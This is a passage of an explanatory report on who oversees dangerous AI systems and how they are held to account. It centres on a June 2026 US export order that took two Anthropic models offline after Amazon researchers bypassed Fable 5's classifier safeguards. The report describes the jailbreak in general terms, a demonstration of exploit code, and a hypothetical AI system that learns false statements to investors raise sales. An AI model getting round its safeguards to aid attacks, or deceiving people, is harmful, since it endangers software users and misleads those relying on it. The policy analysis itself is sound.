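# Oversight Bodies for Dangerous AI Systems: Their Powers and Who Holds Them to Account

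## What an AI oversight body does and what accountability means

An AI oversight body is a public or publicly authorised organisation that examines AI systems or supervises their developers, meaning the companies and other organisations that train AI models. Much of its work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because the same model can draft a letter, write software and look for weaknesses in a computer network. A danger finding is an official conclusion that a system poses a risk serious enough to justify intervention. A developer can lose its main product because of such a finding, and failing to make one when the danger is real can expose the public to harm. In June 2026, a US government order took two models of the American developer Anthropic offline, which made it a practical question who may make a danger finding and who can hold the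 decision-maker to account.

### Four jobs

Oversight can mean testing systems, making rules, giving orders or investigating failures. Some governments give several of these jobs to one body, while others divide them among several.

A testing body runs a model through tasks and reports what the model can do. One such body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department's standards institute. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) cites the center among the sources for an estimate that leading Chinese models trail the strongest closed US models by about three to eight months. A body that tests systems but cannot give binding orders is an evaluator, and it relies on others to act on its findings.

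Prabhakar and colleagues point out that a legislature can create a duty and leave the details of how it works to later rule-making. Voluntary guidance may describe good practice in more detail than a binding law, but a company that ignores it faces no penalty. The European Commission, the EU's executive, issues guidance and implementing measures under the AI Act, a 2024 law whose duties vary with the type of system and the role of the company.

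A body that can give binding orders or impose penalties is a regulator. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces parts of the AI Act, and authorities in the member states enforce others. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute, so federal agencies rely largely on powers from older laws.

AI has no well-established body that specializes in investigating failures. One model is the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, including crashes of cars with automated driving, and recommends changes but cannot order them. Without such a body, a regulator tends to investigate AI failures, even though its own earlier decisions may be among the causes. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) compares AI governance with administrative law and notes that US agencies often combine such jobs by making rules,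 deciding cases and investigating violations.

### Accountability as a relationship

Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The forum may be a person, such as a minister, or a body, such as a court or legislature. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This definition is narrower than everyday political usage, in which "accountable" is a word of praise, close to "honest" or "responsive". Bovens complains that the term has come to resemble a dustbin of good intentions. His later paper, *Two Concepts of Accountability*, separates accountability as a virtue from accountability as a mechanism. The narrow definition describes the mechanism, and its advantage is that an observer can check whether each part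 exists.

Some scholars think reporting and debate are enough for accountability. Bovens sides with those who also require at least the possibility of consequences, because without it the actor is only supplying information. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" to include ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but still obtain redress. The consequences may also come from outside the forum, as when an audit office exposes waste and parliament then puts pressure on the minister.

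The definition excludes transparency, participation and control, which people often offer in place of accountability. Transparency, such as publishing documents, helps a forum but does not create one. Participation means consulting interested parties before a decision, whereas accountability comes afterwards. Control is broader than accountability, since a superior can direct a subordinate through orders or money without asking for a justification.

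### An invented case

Suppose a government evaluator tests a popular model and finds that, on request, it will locate a flaw in software that hospitals use and write code to exploit it. The evaluator reports this to an agency that can give orders. The agency determines that the model is dangerous and orders the developer to block the capability within a week. The agency is part of a department headed by a minister, and it acts under a law that the legislature passed.

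| Who must explain | To whom | What it owes | What may follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Agency | Its own test results, an account of its safeguards and why they failed, and proof of the repair | A stricter order or a fine |
| Agency | Minister | The evidence of danger and the reasons for choosing this order | Pressure to change course; in some systems, dismissal of the agency's head |
| Agency | Court, if the developer sues | The legal power it used and the procedure it followed | The court annuls the order |
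| Minister | Legislature | An account of the agency's conduct and of the minister's own supervision | Calls for resignation, a smaller budget, a changed law |
| Legislature | Voters | An account of the powers it granted and how it watched over their use | Lost seats |

The political rows follow the chain that Bovens describes for parliamentary democracies. Voters delegate to representatives, who delegate to ministers, who delegate to civil servants and agencies, and accountability runs in the opposite direction. Everyone in the middle is both a forum, which holds the link below to account, and an actor, which answers to the link above. In the United States, a department secretary or the president has roughly the minister's place in the chain, but neither needs the legislature's continuing confidence to stay in office.

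The second column omits the developer, although the agency owes it something too, normally reasons and a chance to respond. In Bovens's terms, the developer is not the agency's forum, because it cannot pass judgement on the agency and can only bring it before a court that can. The agency also would not discharge its duties by publishing the test report on its website, or by having invited developers to comment on its testing methods the year before.

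The agency answers to several forums that want different information and judge by different standards, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. A court asks whether an order was lawful, a minister may care whether it was wise, and professional peers would ask whether the testing was competent. An order can satisfy one forum and fail with another. The forums, in turn, face the problem of many hands, because several officials contribute to a single order. A tester ran the experiment, a manager summarised it, a lawyer drafted the order and the head signed it, perhaps after the official who designed the test had left. Courts usually deal with this by treating the agency as a single body. Legislatures tend to call the head, who answers for everyone below and can then question them internally. Bovens argues that judging each official by their own contribution is fairer, but an outsider often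 cannot work out who contributed what.

All of these forums know less about AI than the agency does. Caputo treats this as the central difficulty of administrative law. Legislatures create expert agencies because they lack the expertise themselves, but an agency's aims may drift from its public purpose, for instance through capture, when it comes to serve the firms it regulates. The usual remedy is procedural. A judge who cannot tell whether a cyberattack test was sound can still check whether the agency considered the whole record and gave its true reasons rather than ones it made up later.

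### Why the AI system is not the actor

The table has no row for the model, although the model wrote the attack code. Under English law an AI system has no legal personality, the status that lets a person or company own property, make contracts and appear in court. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the law reform body for England and Wales, explains that claimants therefore cannot sue an AI system and the state cannot prosecute one. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics under a senior judge, took the same position in a legal statement of July 2026. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports that an AI system cannot owe duties or incur liability, so nobody can be vicariously liable for its actions in the way an employer is for an employee's. Several US states have gone further and passed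 laws against AI personhood. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists Idaho, North Dakota and Utah, with bills pending elsewhere.

This could change, as legal systems have already granted personality to companies, to temples in India and to a river in New Zealand. The Law Commission sets out arguments for and against extending it to some AI systems. The main argument in favour is that it might fill gaps in liability. One argument against is that developers would use their systems to shield themselves from liability. A system would also need money of its own before a court could make it pay. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) argues the point about gaps most strongly for AI agents with no identifiable owner, because a search for the responsible human or company may be futile. That is a real problem for such agents, but the argument is weaker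 where a known company trains the model and sells access to it, as in the hospital case.

Even if the law changed, a current model would fit Bovens's scheme badly, because the scheme requires an actor to explain its conduct and be open to consequences. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) argues that an AI system's explanation of its own reasoning, however plausible, has no necessary connection with the truth. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (Lauwaert and Oimann, 2025) argues that blaming something makes no sense unless the blame can affect it, physically or mentally, and that blame cannot affect present AI systems in either way. That argument concerns moral blame and does not settle the legal question, since courts fine companies, which feel nothing either. But a company, unlike a current model, has assets to lose and directors who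 can appear before a committee.

The law therefore looks to the people and companies around the system. Reed and colleagues describe a supply chain with four positions. The developer trains the model and knows its general limitations, but not how others will use it. The deployer adapts the model for a particular purpose, often with less technical skill than the developer. The user operates the adapted system and understands the setting best, but may not know about faults the developer has already found. The recipient experiences the result but has no part in producing it. The AI Act uses "deployer" for what this scheme calls the user.

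In a non-binding statement on the law of England and Wales, the Taskforce expects contracts to allocate most of the risk between businesses. Where no contract applies, the main basis for liability is negligence, which requires a duty of care, a breach of it and foreseeable harm. According to SCL's summary, careless users are likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, and developers of narrow applications may often owe a duty of care. Developers of general-purpose models are less likely to be liable when harm comes from a use that they could not foresee or that somebody downstream tested badly. The law firm Pinsent Masons reads the statement to mean that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable.

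Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. The developer in the hospital case could still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that its model did not cause it, or that others were at fault.

### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that this search for a human must sometimes fail, and that it would then be unjust to blame someone anyway. Andreas Matthias (2004) named this argument in *The responsibility gap*. Matthias argues that people are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and could choose freely among alternatives. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator through a manual that specifies what the machine will do.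 If the machine departs from the specification, the manufacturer is responsible; otherwise the operator is. But a machine that learns in use changes its own rules. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that learns to judge terrain from its own camera and then drives into a hole. The operator did not command this, and the programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the decision rested on experience the rover gathered after landing. Neither had control, so neither can fairly be blamed. Matthias concludes that, since society will not give up such machines, it faces a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

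The main objection is to the condition about control. Lauwaert and Oimann describe a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. Most people would hold the driver responsible despite the loss of control, because the driver knew a seizure could happen, could weigh that risk and chose to drive. On this view, someone who deploys an autonomous weapon or rides in a self-driving car is in the same position. Users can predict the kind of accident that could happen, though not the exact one, and those who haven't thought about it should have. Lauwaert and Oimann concede that a responsibility gap may remain where nobody could have foreseen the harm, but they add that this need not be a disaster, since engineers can often stop a fault from recurring without anyone being punished.

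English negligence law works in a similar way, up to a point. The Law Commission considers a thoroughly tested household robot that injures an infant for reasons nobody can discover. A court need not find that the makers could have foreseen exactly how the injury would happen, and it is foreseeable that a robot moving around a home might hurt a child. Yet if the makers took every reasonable precaution, they breached no duty, and the family may have nobody to sue. The gap in liability is wider for crimes that require a guilty mind. In another example, a company lets an AI system write to investors, and the system learns that false statements increase sales. No employee read the messages, so a prosecutor may struggle to prove that the company knew the statements were false or recklessly took that risk. The Commission also observes that people already suffer harms for which no one is liable,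 and that the question is whether a particular gap is acceptable.

The reply seems the stronger argument where the person who takes the risk knows about it, as the driver does. It is weaker along a supply chain in which, as Reed and colleagues stress, no single company has complete information. But once an oversight body has told a developer that its model writes working attacks on hospital software, the developer can hardly call the next such attack unforeseeable. Accountability in Bovens's sense also requires less than blame does. A legislature can make a developer explain what its model did, and repair it, before anyone has decided whether the developer was at fault.

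### Two kinds of error

An agency that decides whether a system is dangerous can mistakenly stop a safe system or leave a dangerous one running. Reducing one error usually increases the other, unless the evidence improves. Matthias gives the example of a program that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, and accepted that it would more often alarm healthy patients. He thinks they chose correctly, because a missed cancer is the more dangerous mistake, though a false alarm also causes financial and emotional harm. An agency makes the same kind of choice when it decides how much evidence to demand, and the answer depends on how much harm each error would do.

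The two errors harm different people, who turn to different forums. If the agency in the hospital case is wrong and the model was harmless, the developer knows at once that it has lost sales. Its customers know too, and they may include hospital security staff who used the model to find flaws before attackers did. The developer has a signed, dated order that it can take to court. Bovens considers legal accountability the least ambiguous kind because courts apply detailed standards that exist before the dispute begins.

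If the agency clears a dangerous model, there is no victim until an attack takes place, and a hospital that loses its records may never learn which model the attacker used. If the agency never opened a case, there may be no order to challenge and no signature on a decision. Accountability is likely to come later, through politics, when a legislative committee or an auditor asks, under press scrutiny, why the agency did not act. They apply looser standards than a court and may ask whether the agency should have known about the danger. The person held responsible may be a minister who never saw the test results.

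This tendency has exceptions. Legislators may attack an agency for closing down a successful domestic product, and a hospital that was harmed may find grounds to sue. But the imbalance gives an agency reasons to favor or avoid intervention that have little to do with the danger. If developers' lawsuits are the only challenge it regularly faces, it learns to avoid unjustified orders but hears little about the systems it should have stopped. After a public disaster the pressure reverses, and the safest course for officials may be to stop any doubtful system. Missing records make the imbalance worse, because an order normally comes with reasons, while a decision to do nothing often leaves nothing for a later inquiry to examine.

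## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to two models it had released three days earlier, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic shut both down for all users that evening. Fable 5, the version for the general public, came back on July 1. As in the invented hospital case, officials feared that a model would find software flaws and help someone exploit them. But here the warning came from Amazon, a private company and a large investor in Anthropic. The department acted under export law, which lets it decide what American companies may send abroad and to whom.

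### The voluntary system of June 2

Ten days earlier, President Donald Trump had signed an executive order about the same kind of danger, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave several departments 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under this framework, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, would use classified tests to decide which models had cyber capabilities strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. According to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, Trump dropped an earlier plan for a 90-day window after industry leaders argued that it would slow American developers relative to China.

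Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. This is narrower than the explicit bar on mandatory licensing described in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), because Trump declined to create a new power but did not forbid departments to use existing ones. Section 5 preserves any authority that other laws give them, and the Commerce Department already had authority over exports.

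The R Street Institute calls the June 12 action the preclearance regime that Trump had disclaimed, applied with less process than the voluntary system. This overstates the action's legal form, since the department acted after the release, against one company, under a 2018 statute. It is more accurate about the practical effect, since an administration official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the administration (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

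### Release and warning

Anthropic had introduced its first Mythos model in April and restricted it to Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that used it to find and repair flaws in important software. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released on June 9, share one underlying model but have different safeguards. In Fable 5, smaller AI systems called classifiers detect requests about subjects such as cybersecurity and biology and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic released Mythos 5, which lacks the cyber safeguards, only to Glasswing partners.

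A jailbreak is a technique for getting around such safeguards. A universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities, while a narrow one unlocks a particular behaviour. Anthropic reported in its launch post that outside testers in a bounty programme had found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government evaluator, had made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic added that preventing jailbreaks completely was probably impossible.

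The US government had also reviewed Fable 5, but it is unclear whether it approved the release. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that it had. Another told Axios only that the government had known about the planned release and had not objected. No law required the government's approval or its non-objection, but the difference affects how surprised each side could fairly be three days later.

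Researchers at Amazon then found prompts that led Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Accounts differ on how the finding reached the government. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites two people familiar with Amazon. By their account, Amazon promptly told Anthropic, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the problem on June 11 during a White House call about something else. Officials encouraged Jassy to contact Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and Jassy told Bessent that the cyber capabilities of all frontier models were a concern, including those of other developers. A different person told Politico that Amazon was answering the administration's request for feedback (*Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic*, 2026). Axios reported that at least five other companies also called officials that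 night or the next morning, but did not name them.

Officials already distrusted Anthropic's handling of Mythos. They had approved 111 organisations for access, and the company later told them it had added about 50 more. Herrera and Nolan, drawing on the Washington Post, report that one was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. They also report that the NSA was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The White House told Axios that it had first threatened such controls over this episode (*They screwed us*, 2026). A source close to Anthropic replied that Anthropic had cut off the customer without any such threat. Anthropic was also in court over the Pentagon's separate decision to label it a supply chain risk.

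### The calls and the letter

On the morning of Friday, June 12, Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and other officials met to discuss the model. A White House official told Politico that they checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and felt they had "proof". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined three calls with administration officials that day. He argued that the bypass was specific and less risky than a broader jailbreak. Quartz (2026) reports that Trump personally authorised the restriction and chose Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to coordinate the matter.

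Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. It was an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company that it now needs an export licence for a specified item. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The letters take effect without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule. Anthropic now needed a licence to send either model to any country or to release it to any foreign person anywhere. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply.

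Two news agencies that saw the letter summarised its reasoning differently. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, says the reason was fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions. The accounts are compatible because Lutnick named a type of risk without giving the facts behind it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. It is for the courts to decide whether export law covers remote access to a model.

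The public learned of the order from Anthropic, which announced it that night. The text came out four days later, when Bloomberg published it.

### Why every user lost access

Lutnick's order covered access by foreign nationals, not American citizens. US export rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. The order therefore covered a Canadian engineer working in San Francisco on a visa, even one employed by Anthropic. The R Street Institute points out that people don't state their nationality when they open an account and can easily disguise their location. Anthropic explained that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. By about 10 p.m. both models were offline, while Anthropic's other models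 stayed available.

In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) suggests in passing that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. Anthropic's explanation is convincing for Fable 5 because the model had so many public users. Mythos 5 was used by a small number of known organisations, so sorting them might have been more practical, but Anthropic would still have had to identify every foreign employee of every American partner.

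Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that allied governments lost a tool that many already used to look for weaknesses in critical systems. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a nation dependent on others for its technology could be "unplugged overnight". HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the European Commission warned that the controls should not discriminate.

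### How grave the flaw was

David Sacks, a Trump adviser and the administration's former AI chief, gave the government's case in a post on X on June 13. He described it as his personal understanding after conversations with people inside and outside government, so it is partly second-hand. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks wrote that the bypass breached the guardrails separating the consumer model from the unrestricted cyber capabilities of Mythos. He argued that Anthropic had itself lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon, and that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon should be considered serious.

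Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the order, describes a much smaller problem. The technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic also reported that other public models could find them without any bypass.

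Unlike the first statement, Anthropic's later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), says that in one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic also reports that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tested could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model.

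Some outside experts agreed with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions normal defenders would ask, and that the government's response seemed far out of line with the report's contents. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

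The two sides were partly arguing about different things. Anthropic looked at what the technique had produced, while officials worried about what the model could do without its safeguards, since Anthropic itself had advertised it as having the strongest cyber capabilities in the world. An official likewise told Axios that other developers received no such letter because their models did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is a good answer only if no variation of the technique could get the model to do more than routine tasks.

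The published evidence favors Anthropic. Its tests are specific, and the government has not publicly given an example of the bypass exposing an ability unique to Mythos. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's evaluator, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. But most of this evidence, including the account of the researchers' view, comes from Anthropic, whose product was at stake. The NSA's check, which helped persuade officials to act, is publicly known only from an anonymous official's remark.

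The bypass alone also cannot explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which had no cyber safeguards to bypass. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reports from one unnamed source that officials acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access in its conversations about the Fable jailbreak. Lutnick's stated reason, diversion to foreign military intelligence, fits a concern about who had Mythos at least as well as one about Fable's safeguards. If both concerns lay behind the order, Anthropic addressed only the one about Fable's safeguards on June 12.

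### Whether Anthropic refused to fix it

Sacks wrote that the administration asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A senior White House official told Politico that export controls were a last resort after "begging them for hours". A person close to the company said that officials did not beg or ask, and gave only a 90-minute deadline with no details of the threat.

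The timing helps reconcile these accounts. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down. That deadline would have passed at 2:30, almost three hours before the letter arrived, so the government could have issued a short ultimatum and then argued with the company for much of the afternoon. The accounts do conflict on when the talks started, which an official told Axios was early on Friday. By Anthropic's account, the company learned that the government wanted the models offline a little over four hours before it received the binding order, which it then had to obey immediately.

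What Amodei turned down is harder to establish. By the administration's own account to Politico, officials urged Anthropic to remove the model and work with them on the vulnerabilities. Amodei asked for more time and information and did not commit to withdrawing it. That amounts to refusing to withdraw the model immediately, not refusing to repair it. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the company's opening position was that this was "not a real issue" and that it would do nothing. A source close to Anthropic denied that it had refused to resolve the matter. None of these accounts describes a specific repair that the company rejected. Anthropic later took roughly two weeks to train a new classifier, so an instruction to fix the flaw within 90 minutes would in practice have meant withdrawing the model.

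Officials also complained to Axios that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the June 2 executive order. The charge is weak because the order imposed no requirements on developers, and the framework it called for was not due until August.

Anthropic did not dispute that a government should have the power to stop a dangerous model. Rozenshtein notes that Amodei had called for such a power in an essay published days before the letter, based on third-party assessment and with protection against political favouritism. The company objected that Lutnick had not used a transparent statutory process or grounded the decision in technical facts.

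### How the models came back

Anthropic sent three senior security staff to Washington that weekend, and they met officials at the Commerce Department on June 15. Herrera and Nolan report that talks had reached an impasse by the following day. Lutnick partly relented on June 26 in a letter allowing Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to listed organisations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign employees. The list covered more than 100 US institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

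The model with fewer safeguards returned first, presumably because the department could choose who used it. Fable 5 was for everyone, so its return depended on confidence in its safeguards. On the same day, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to government-approved partners. OpenAI had received no export order, but it knew about the one Anthropic had received. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI limited the release at the government's request and that the company called the arrangement a short-term step.

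On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models. The law firm Spencer Fane lists three commitments by Anthropic that Lutnick's letter identifies:

- to detect and address security risks proactively;
- to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases;
- to inform the government of malicious activity.

Anthropic published a longer list of commitments, some of which continued existing work. It promised designated government partners early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. These promises were formally voluntary, but Anthropic made them while the department controlled whether it could sell its newest product. They gave the government much of what the June 2 order had left to each developer's choice, though only from one company.

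Lutnick gave a brief public explanation in a post on X, writing that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). The technical account again comes from Anthropic, which says its new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Users therefore got back a slightly less useful model, whether or not the original flaw had been dangerous.

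Anthropic has also begun drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a technique on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easily someone could discover it and turn it into an attack. Such a scale would have given both sides a common basis for argument on June 12. But Anthropic has an interest in how the scale is designed, because by its own tests Amazon's finding would have scored low on the first measure.

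### Who answered to whom

Anthropic had to explain itself to officials almost daily, while the Commerce Department faced slower questioning. On June 18, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked the department for its legal authority and technical evaluations, according to the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026). A customer with employees in Canada sued five days later. Most customers had no part in the talks and could only read Anthropic's statements. Foreign users were in a worse position because the order targeted them and they could not vote against anyone responsible for it. Their governments could complain to Washington or look for another supplier.

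| Who had to explain | Who could demand an explanation | Who received one | What could follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The Commerce Department and the White House; customers at home and abroad could ask about their lost service | Officials, in calls and meetings from June 12; customers and foreign users, in public statements and an apology | Penalties for disobeying the order; lost sales as customers moved elsewhere |
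| Amazon | A congressional committee could summon its executives; officials and Anthropic could ask | Officials and Anthropic learned of the finding; the public got a statement declining to give details | Damaged relations with a company in which it had invested at least $13 billion; no obvious legal penalty |
| Commerce Department | The president; Congress; a court, once a customer sued | Anthropic, in a letter without supporting facts; customers and foreign users, only Lutnick's brief public remarks | Trump could reverse the order or dismiss Lutnick; Congress could change the law; a court could annul the order |
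| White House | Congress and US voters; foreign governments could only protest | Reporters, mostly from anonymous officials; the public, through Sacks's post | Lost votes or new limits from Congress; allies turning to non-American models |

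## Where the agency sits and who controls its leaders

Every official who took part in the June 12 decision worked for President Trump, who could have dismissed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at any time without giving a reason. The government's main evaluator of AI models is a small unit in Lutnick's department. Congress could have given the power to stop a model, or the job of testing it, to a different kind of body, and American proposals from the past two years cover most of the options.

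| Legal form | Who chooses and dismisses the head | Who pays | Who can overrule it, apart from courts | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit inside a department | The department's secretary, under the president | Congress, through the department's budget | The secretary and the president | A superior holds back a finding or reorganises the unit |
| New department | The president, who needs the Senate's consent to appoint but not to dismiss | Congress | The president | Its view of what is dangerous changes with each election |
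| Independent commission | The president, with the Senate's consent; formerly dismissal only for cause | Congress, sometimes with fees from industry | Formerly nobody in the executive branch; now the president, through the threat of dismissal | Deadlock, or independence in name only |
| Industry-funded body under a public agency | Usually its own board | The companies it supervises | The public agency | Members write rules that suit themselves |
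| Licensed private verifier | Its owners, though the government can revoke its licence | The developer it examines | The licensing official | Verifiers attract clients by being lenient |

### The testing center in the Commerce Department

The Biden administration founded the evaluator as the US AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) still houses the center, and its official page now has the name *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The new name follows Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence, according to a November 8 Associated Press (AP) report carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

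The center makes voluntary agreements with developers and runs unclassified tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. It also has a promotional role, because NIST expects it to defend American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

A secretary can rename such a unit and change its mission because no statute of its own protects it. No such statute protects its right to publish either. On June 9, the day Anthropic released Fable 5, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration carried out the June 2 executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's account, which relied on unnamed sources. One of the officials who gave the instruction was National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross,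 who works in the White House, not the Commerce Department. The center could still test models and share the results within the government.

The center paused only some of its publishing, though the AP wrote in November that it had stopped publishing its research. NIST has since listed assessments of two models that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June and August. It has also published draft guidance, open for comment until February 2027, on measuring how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. The pause seems to have mainly affected reports on American models, where a bad result could embarrass a domestic company or the officials who let it release the model. In the argument over Fable 5, the pause also left outsiders without a published evaluation they could use to check Anthropic's account of what the center's researchers thought. In August, members of Congress began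 asking why the reports had stopped.

The department hired a director for the center in April and fired him within days, the AP reports. Stanciuc (2026) reported on July 21, in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, that the next director, Chris Fall, had resigned after about three months. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then became acting head, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). The center still had no permanent leader in November.

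Meanwhile, control was moving towards the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information, says that in about April Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the center: Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy. By October 12 the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the same two men. A White House official explained that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the center's leaders needed to be closer to decisions about AI. Four weeks later the AP reported that a White House office had become the center's informal superior, citing two former officials who asked for anonymity to protect current staff.

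The president is entitled to supervise the center, and its staff already answered to him through Raman and Lutnick. But an informal line of command makes it harder to tell who is responsible. If an evaluation never appears, Raman can tell a congressional committee that the instruction came from elsewhere, and the person who gave it may have no official role at the center. Critics told the AP that the White House might soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to Trump could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions.

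The center would benefit from the money. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of the UK's AI Security Institute. OpenAI, whose models the center tests, has also asked policymakers to give the center more funds and support.

### Giving the job to another department

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a September 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would put testing in the Department of Energy. Congress has not passed it. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the bill covers any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The developer would have to hand over its code, training data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) on request. It could not release the model without taking part in the testing, and violations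 would cost at least $1 million a day.

The Department of Energy has some of the world's most powerful supercomputers and long experience of secret research, so it could run tests that the small center at NIST could not. The disadvantage is political. The energy secretary is a member of the president's cabinet, and critics ask why an energy department should decide which software can go on sale.

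The bill gives Congress two unusual controls. The secretary could propose changing which models the bill covers, but Congress would have to approve the change by joint resolution. This would stop an administration from quietly exempting a favored developer. It also means that if better methods produce dangerous models with less computing power, those models would escape testing until Congress acts. The program would also expire after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days and update it every year.

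A September 2026 bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, which has not become law, goes further by proposing a new Department of Artificial Intelligence. The department would give AI a cabinet seat, a separate budget and a secretary responsible for no other industry. The Senate would vote on the secretary, whereas it has no vote on a unit head appointed by the Commerce Secretary. A new department would raise the rank of the official who makes a danger finding, but the president could still dismiss that official at will, as he can dismiss Lutnick.

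### How removal protection ended

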